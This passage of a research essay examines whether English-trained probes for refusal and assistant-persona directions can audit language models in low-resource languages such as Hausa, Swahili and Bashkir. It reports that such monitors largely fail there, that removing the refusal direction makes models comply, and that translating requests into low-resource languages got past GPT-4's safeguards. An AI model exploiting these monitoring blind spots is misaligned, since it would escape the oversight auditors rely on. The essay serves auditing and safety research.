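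Beibitkhan also told the models to translate each question into English, answer it there and translate the answer back. This lowered the English-first models' scores by about 1 point, but raised those of Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2 by about 2 points in Kazakh and 4 in Mongolian. Beibitkhan suggests that English-first models already work through English internally. If so, the result would be rare indirect evidence about the hidden states of closed models. But the English-first models had little room to improve, and a change of 1 point across 250 answers is too small to mean much.

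### Ceilings and missing languages

Translated exams are becoming too easy to show a gap between languages. Fable 5.2 reaches between 98.5 and 99.8 percent of its English score in all 14 languages in Anthropic's table. The scores leave out questions that safety filters blocked or that the model didn't answer. These make up as much as 1.7 percent of the total, which is as large as the remaining shortfall in Yoruba. A harder exam might reveal larger differences between languages, as the altered maths problems did for gpt-oss-120b.

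The bigger problem is that the tables leave out many low-resource languages. Anthropic reports only 15 of Global-MMLU's 42 languages, including English, and omits Somali, Shona and Sinhala. OpenAI's gpt-oss table has 14 languages and drops Amharic and Northern Sotho, which the company had tested for GPT-4o. Tigrinya and Nuer, which stayed near zero on retrieval even in Llama 3.1 70B, appear in none of these tables.

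Older results show how much difference this makes. *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of tests for African languages, tested four OpenAI models on the same questions. The table gives the percentage accuracy of all but GPT-4 Turbo on one of the tests.

| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o's gap to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.0 | 82.6 | 87.4 | – |
| Swahili | 52.4 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
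| Yoruba | 37.2 | 48.4 | 61.2 | 26.2 |
| Amharic | 31.2 | 37.2 | 59.8 | 27.6 |
| Wolof | 32.8 | 31.6 | 37.8 | 49.6 |
| Ewe | 34.8 | 28.0 | 33.6 | 53.8 |

From GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, scores rose 24 points in Yoruba and almost 29 in Amharic, but only 5 in Wolof, spoken in Senegal, and not at all in Ewe, spoken in Ghana and Togo. A table that ended at Yoruba would have shown every language improving. These models are two years old, and their successors may well have raised Ewe's very low score, but we can't check this in the developers' current tables.

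## Would an audit built on English internals work in a low-resource language?

An auditor who has a model's weights can read its hidden states in any language, including those missing from developers' accuracy tables. But the detectors for reading these states are mostly built on English. In tests on open models, mainly of 7 to 32 billion parameters, such detectors get worse in low-resource languages. The results differ on how much worse, and on whether a few examples in the language are enough to fix the problem.

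### Building a probe

The auditor starts with two sets of English prompts, a few hundred harmful and a few hundred harmless, and runs the model on each. For every prompt they save the hidden state at one chosen layer, usually at the last token. They average the harmful states and the harmless states separately, then subtract the harmless average, m, from the harmful one. The result, r, is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. It is the direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. A new text with hidden state h gets the score

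score = (h − m) · r / (r · r)

where the dot means multiplying two lists position by position and adding up the products. Dividing by r · r fixes the scale, so that harmless English prompts average 0 and harmful ones average 1. Finally, the auditor picks a threshold, and the probe flags every text that scores above it.

As an invented example, suppose the scores in each English group form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the auditor sets the threshold halfway between the two averages, at 0.5. The threshold is then two standard deviations below the harmful average and two above the harmless one, so the probe catches 97.7 percent of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 2.3 percent of harmless ones.

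In another language, harmful text may move the hidden state less far along r. The table shows what happens if harmless prompts still average 0 and the spread stays the same. Ranking accuracy (AUC) is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The new threshold is halfway between the harmful and harmless averages in that language.

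| Share of the English signal kept | Caught at the English threshold | Ranking accuracy | Caught at a new threshold | False alarms at the new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.7% | 0.998 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 80% | 88% | 0.99 | 95% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.92 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.61 | 58% | 42% |

If half the signal survives, the new threshold makes the probe useful again, although the probe flags one in six harmless prompts. If only 10 percent survives, no threshold does much better than guessing.

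All the scores in a language can also be lower. If harmless Hausa prompts averaged −0.5 and harmful ones 0.5, the English threshold would again catch only half of the harmful ones. But ranking accuracy would still be 0.998, and a threshold of 0 would fix the probe completely. An auditor who knows only that the probe catches half the harmful prompts can't tell whether changing the threshold would be enough to fix it.

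### Four African languages

Harmful requests are the usual test case because this direction also affects behaviour. Removing it from the hidden states makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and adding it makes the model refuse, so researchers often call it the refusal direction. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found roughly parallel directions in 14 languages, of which only Yoruba is clearly low-resource.

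Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, tested Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, all of which they class as low-resource. They translated a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and native speakers corrected the translations. The speakers then rewrote each request in the way people in their community would put it. In each language, the researchers computed the same difference between harmful and harmless averages, r′, and measured how much of it lies along the English direction:

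retained signal = (r · r′) / (r · r)

This is the "share kept" in the invented example. The table gives it for the corrected translations at layer 16 of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10 percent. Six are negative, meaning that in those cases harmful prompts scored lower on average than harmless ones in the same language. Even Swahili in Llama would do badly in the invented example, where the English threshold catches about 18 percent of harmful prompts when the signal is 27 percent.

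The models distinguished the two groups of prompts in these languages, but mostly along other directions. Dividing each retained signal by the cosine between r and r′ gives the length of r′ relative to r, which was between 0.3 and 0.6 in every case. Some of the difference between the groups may come from topic or sentence length rather than harm. Rewriting the requests in local idiom lowered the retained signal for Hausa by only 2 to 3 points in all three models and had smaller or mixed effects in the other languages.

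The retained signal did not predict behaviour well either. Averaged over the models, the probability of a standard refusal phrase was highest in Hausa, at 3.6 percent, although Hausa retained almost none of the signal. In Swahili it was 0.2 percent. This measure misses refusals that are worded unusually or in the wrong language, and Oppong and colleagues warn that the tokeniser's heavy splitting of Amharic words probably distorts the Amharic figures too.

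### A direction that does transfer

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, got a much more hopeful result with similar models (Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B). They built one direction from ten high-resource languages and tested it in 23 languages. Six of the 23 were low-resource, which they define as less than 0.1 percent of Common Crawl: Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

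The models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in the high-resource languages and 43.9 percent in the low-resource ones. The direction still ranked prompts well, with accuracy above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in the weakest, including cases where the model rarely refused. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range associated with refusal.

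A threshold set on high-resource languages therefore worked poorly, especially in Qwen and Llama. One or two harmful and harmless examples per language were often enough to set a better one. Building a new direction from the same few examples usually gave worse results, which suggests that the original direction was sound and only the threshold was wrong.

How well the repair carries over between low-resource languages depends on the model. Aziz and colleagues added examples from one such language to the training set and tested the classifier on the others. In Gemma, its average F1 was 0.91 both on the language that supplied the examples and on the others. In Llama, it was 0.80 on the language that supplied the examples and 0.63 on the others. Flagging all of their 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts would score 0.70, which is better than Llama's classifier did on the other languages.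 Examples in one low-resource language, such as Khmer, therefore can't be relied on to set the threshold for another, such as Yoruba.

They also used the classifier to steer the models, adding the direction whenever it flagged a prompt. With 32 examples per class from each language, the models refused 67.2 percent of harmful low-resource requests and 12.7 percent of harmless ones. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94 percent of the harmful requests that still got an answer. In Qwen, it had flagged 68 percent of them, but the model answered anyway. The Qwen failures are still bad for users, but they are easier for an auditor to catch because the warning is present in the hidden states even though the model doesn't act on it.

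### Reconciling the two results

Differences in measurement account for part of the disagreement. A signal that keeps 10 percent of its English strength is useless if the scores spread as widely as they do in English, but if the spread also shrinks to a tenth, ranking works as well as it does in English. Oppong and colleagues report the averages but not the spread along the English direction, so their figures don't show how well a new threshold would work.

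That can't explain the negative values. If harmful Amharic prompts in Llama score lower than harmless ones on average, a probe will usually rank them in the wrong order. The choice of layer probably matters here. Oppong and colleagues read layer 16 in every model, while Aziz and colleagues chose the layer where removing the direction reduced refusal most, which was layer 10 in Llama and 15 in Qwen. A direction averaged over ten languages is also less specific to English. The two groups used different prompts too, and blatantly harmful requests are easier to separate from everyday questions than borderline ones are.

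Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, shows how much the layer can matter. Using Qwen2.5 14B, the paper adds Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, to the earlier 14-language test. The silhouette score measures how well harmful and harmless prompts separate by comparing a prompt's distance from its own group with its distance from the other. A score of 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and 0 means they overlap. Resource class is an existing scale from 0 to 5.

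| Language | Resource class | Silhouette score | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9% |
| Belarusian | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7% |
| Yoruba | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5% |
| Tajik | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0% |
| Bashkir | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9% |

A probe can rank accurately even when the silhouette score is low, because the score uses every dimension of the hidden state and the probe uses only one direction. At layer 30, which Ivanova used for the comparison, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one (a cosine of −0.01), which is more worrying for an auditor. The best match with English was at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik, so a single English probe at layer 30 would miss a signal that exists elsewhere in the network.

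It is easy to fit an English probe at every layer, but choosing the right one for Bashkir requires labelled Bashkir examples. The best of many layers will also look somewhat good by chance, as it does for retrieval scores. Ivanova tested one model and checked the Bashkir translations using knowledge of Russian and Turkish, so the exact layers may not replicate.

Audits that read sparse autoencoder features instead of a single direction also depend on which languages the autoencoder was trained on. In *Multilingual Steering by Design*, autoencoders trained on several languages steered the output of Gemma 2 9B better than English-only ones, with smaller gains in Llama 3.1 8B.

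### The assistant persona in 31 languages

Refusal is one of several behaviours with a known direction. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, studied the direction that separates a model's usual helpful manner from the states it enters when it plays a character. A monitor can use this direction to detect when a model drifts out of its normal role. To find the direction in each of 31 languages, they gave Qwen3 32B translated instructions for 30 roles, such as a soldier or a shaman, along with 50 questions, and subtracted the average role-playing state from the average ordinary state.

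The cosine between a language's direction and the English one averaged 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for languages below 0.1 percent of Common Crawl. Spanish was highest at 0.911 and Swahili lowest at 0.378. Sampling noise explains little of the drop. The directions from two English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs 0.886, so if the true English and Swahili directions were identical, noise alone would lower the Swahili cosine only to about 0.93.

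Languages that the tokeniser splits into more pieces also matched English less, even after a correction for their share of Common Crawl. Chinese was an exception to the resource trend, scoring 0.621 despite having plenty of text. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese persona may have a component that the English one lacks, perhaps because training taught the model rules for politically sensitive topics in Chinese.

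An English threshold fails differently from the harmfulness probe. Yoo and colleagues applied a cut-off from earlier English work that marks how far a model may move away from its assistant state. Ordinary English answers were above it, but in all 30 other languages the average ordinary answer was below it, and further below in languages with less text. A monitor that raised an alarm below this cut-off would flag normal conversations in Gujarati.

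Measuring movement from each language's own starting point would remove those false alarms, but it could miss harmful answers in low-resource languages. Yoo and colleagues took answers that a judge model had rated as clearly helping with a harmful request and measured how far each had moved along the English direction. As a share of the typical length of the hidden state, the average distance was 0.080 in high-resource languages, 0.072 in medium-resource ones and 0.057 in low-resource ones. An alarm set at 0.07 would therefore miss the average harmful answer in low-resource languages while catching it in the other two groups.

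This last result is tentative. The groups contained two, three and three languages, and the confidence intervals for the highest and lowest groups overlap (0.066 to 0.094 and 0.041 to 0.070). One of the three low-resource languages was Bengali, which the same paper elsewhere classifies as medium-resource. The judge may also have been less reliable in languages such as Javanese.

### Does a bigger model make the probe work?

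No published study appears to have tested the same probe at several sizes of one model family in languages with very little text. The nearest is the Qwen-Scope comparison of toxic-comment features, which doesn't show whether Amharic gained from size. Yoo and colleagues measured the rank correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl and its match with English in three models. It was 0.77 in Qwen3 32B, 0.83 in Gemma 2 27B and 0.48 in Llama 3.3 70B. The correlation is weakest in the largest model, but the models come from three different developers, so size may have nothing to do with it. The correlation is also a poor measure of how far behind the weakest languages are.

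The Llama 3.1 retrieval scores cover two model sizes, but they are an imperfect guide to safety signals. Llama 3.1 8B matched over 80 percent of Swahili sentences with their translations and only 17 percent of Khmer ones, yet in the tests by Aziz and colleagues its instruction-trained version refused 38.6 percent of harmful requests in Swahili and 44.8 percent in Khmer. In Yoruba, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B have almost equal retrieval scores (0.14 and 0.16), but Gemma refused 66.6 percent of harmful requests and Llama 20.8 percent. Gemma also refused 30 percent of harmless Yoruba requests, so some of its advantage comes from refusing indiscriminately. Matching ordinary sentences with English is probably necessary for an English probe to work well, but it isn't sufficient.

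An average across languages is a poor basis for trusting an audit in any one language. Llama 3.1's average retrieval score rose with model size, but its score for Tigrinya stayed near zero. An auditor who read only the average would expect the probe to have improved in every language.

The probe's output would not correct that impression. Suppose, in the invented example, that an auditor scans 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful. In English the probe flags 98 harmful conversations and about 225 harmless ones, 323 in all. In a language that keeps 10 percent of the signal, it flags about 5 harmful and 225 harmless ones, 230 in all. If none of the conversations were harmful, it would flag about 228. This difference is much smaller than the random variation between samples, so the auditor could not use the number of flags to distinguish a model that answers harmful requests in that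 language from one that never receives any.

### Able to act before the auditor can read

Scale could even make matters worse for a time. To do something useful or harmful with a Swahili request, a model needs only one working route from the request to an answer, such as reasoning in English. An English probe detects the harm only if the harmful meaning lies along the English direction, at the layer and token the auditor chose, and strongly enough to pass the threshold. Extra parameters or longer reasoning may therefore enable the model to answer harmful Swahili requests before the probe can detect them.

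Some small models already seem able to answer harmful requests in a low-resource language where their English internals are a poor guide. Oppong and colleagues show Mistral answering a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, where its retained signal was −7.4 percent. Qwen3 32B also gave clearly useful answers to harmful requests in Swahili, where its persona direction had a cosine of 0.378 with the English one. Outsiders can test a closed model's ability in a language, but they can't examine its internals to make the same comparison.

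The gap may be short-lived or narrow, for two reasons. Accuracy closely follows retrieval scores across an open model's languages, at least when the model answers immediately. And a model that works through written English leaves English text in its reasoning, where an English probe should do well. An auditor can therefore score the model's reasoning and its answer as well as the last token of the request. This doesn't help with a model that goes straight from a Swahili request to a Swahili answer.

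An experiment could show whether the danger is real by measuring accuracy, retrieval and the probe's catch rate in the same languages at several sizes of one model family. Khmer, Odia and Uyghur in Llama 3.1 would be good languages to start with, because they gained so much between 8 and 70 billion parameters. If the catch rate rose as much as retrieval between those sizes, the argument would be much weaker.

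### Too weak to do harm?

If a model can't connect a language to English, it may not be able to do much in that language, which would leave an auditor little to miss. There is some evidence for this. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that models are both less safe and less reliable at following instructions in languages with fewer resources. Native speakers who read the outputs for Oppong and colleagues found models repeating the prompt, inserting Bible verses into Twi and producing corrupted Amharic script. Ivanova counts 88 percent of Bashkir requests as answered because the model did not refuse them, so muddled answers count the same as dangerous ones.

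The reply holds best for the languages a model handles worst, such as Ewe in GPT-4o, where accuracy was barely above guessing. It is much weaker for the languages in between. Qwen3 32B fully played a role in only 38 percent of attempts in low-resource languages, compared with 82 percent in high-resource ones, yet it still produced many harmful answers that the judge rated clear and useful. GPT-4 was a strong model for its time, and according to the review, translating requests into low-resource languages could get past its safeguards 79 percent of the time, compared with under 15 percent for high-resource ones.

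A model can also cause harm without writing the language well. If it understands a request in Tigrinya, it can answer in English, write code, or act through a tool, and understanding a language usually takes less skill than writing it. Some harms take little skill at all, such as wrongly sorting people's applications or messages.

The reply can at least be tested. If the model scores at chance on a reading test in the language, and speakers find its answers useless, the auditor can set that language aside until the developer releases a larger model.

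### Translating into English first

An auditor could avoid the problem by translating each text into English and running the English probe on the translation. This works well for some purposes. If the only question is whether a request is harmful, the translation usually contains enough information to answer it, and the auditor has already tested the probe in English.

If an auditor translates a request into English first, the hidden states come from a different run of the model, on a sentence the user never wrote. These states can't show whether the model recognised the original request as harmful or pursued some hidden aim while answering it. A model may also behave differently in one language alone. Yoo and colleagues cite findings that Qwen3 models refuse politically sensitive questions in Chinese or answer them falsely, although they have the knowledge to answer. An audit of English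 translations could miss such behaviour completely.

Translation also fails most often in the languages where the auditor needs it most, because systems translate a language worse when they have little training text in it. Mistakes tend to remove what is unusual, such as coded words, irony or insults that only make sense locally. Longer conversations are more likely to contain at least one serious translation mistake.

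As a compromise, an auditor could leave the model's run unchanged and rotate its hidden states into the English orientation, as Zhou and colleagues did for well-resourced languages. The auditor would still have to check with harmful examples that the rotated states line up along r, because a rotation fitted on news and encyclopedia sentences may fit harmful requests badly.

### Checking one language at a time

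The only way to know that a probe works in Hausa is to test it on Hausa texts with known labels, which should come from Hausa speakers. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 and found that they often miss variation within a language and harms specific to a culture. Corrected translations are a reasonable start, but the speakers who worked with Oppong and colleagues also wrote requests as people at home would phrase them, and in Hausa those requests scored lower.

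The auditor also needs harmless texts from the same speakers, on similar subjects and in a similar style. Otherwise the probe may appear to work when it is only separating formal from informal Hausa, or long requests from short ones. Running the same cases in English also helps, as *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) does for refusals in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. If the probe fails on a request in both languages, the problem is probably the request, whereas a failure only in Hausa suggests the problem is the language.

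Test cases for hidden aims are harder to get, since a speaker can't write one on request. Researchers could instead train a known misbehaviour into a model. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* does this in English with a multilingual model of 3.35 billion parameters, and looks for the misbehaviour in eight languages. If the misbehaviour appears in a language where the English detector doesn't flag it, the detector has failed there.

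If the test depends on whether the model refused, the tool that labels its answers needs checking too. *AfriGuard* (2026) trained a refusal detector on African-language text. It had an F1 score above 90 out of 100, while an existing multilingual detector that didn't cover African languages scored below 70. An auditor using the weaker detector could mistake its errors for the probe's, or the probe's errors for the detector's.

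The check should include an alignment score because it covers more subjects than the harmful examples can. This should be a retrieval score at the layer the probe reads, since a good score at layer 37 doesn't show good alignment at layer 30. A low score is a reason to distrust even a good result on a few test cases, but a high score, such as Swahili's in Llama 3.1 8B, doesn't remove the need for those tests.

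The auditor should set the threshold with one group of examples and test it on another. A handful may be enough to set it, as Aziz and colleagues found, but the test needs many more. A probe with a true miss rate of 5 percent would catch all the harmful cases in a test of 60 about one time in 22 (0.95 to the power of 60 is 0.046). So 60 cases with no misses only show that the miss rate is probably below 5 percent, and if the probe misses three of the 60, the true rate could be as high as 12 percent. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 percent takes about 300 cases without a miss.

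Testing 60 harmful examples in each of the roughly 60 languages that scored below 0.5 in both Llama models would require about 3,600 harmful examples and at least as many harmless ones, all written by speakers of those languages. If the probe missed 5 percent of harmful examples in every language, it would still catch all 60 in about three of the languages by chance.
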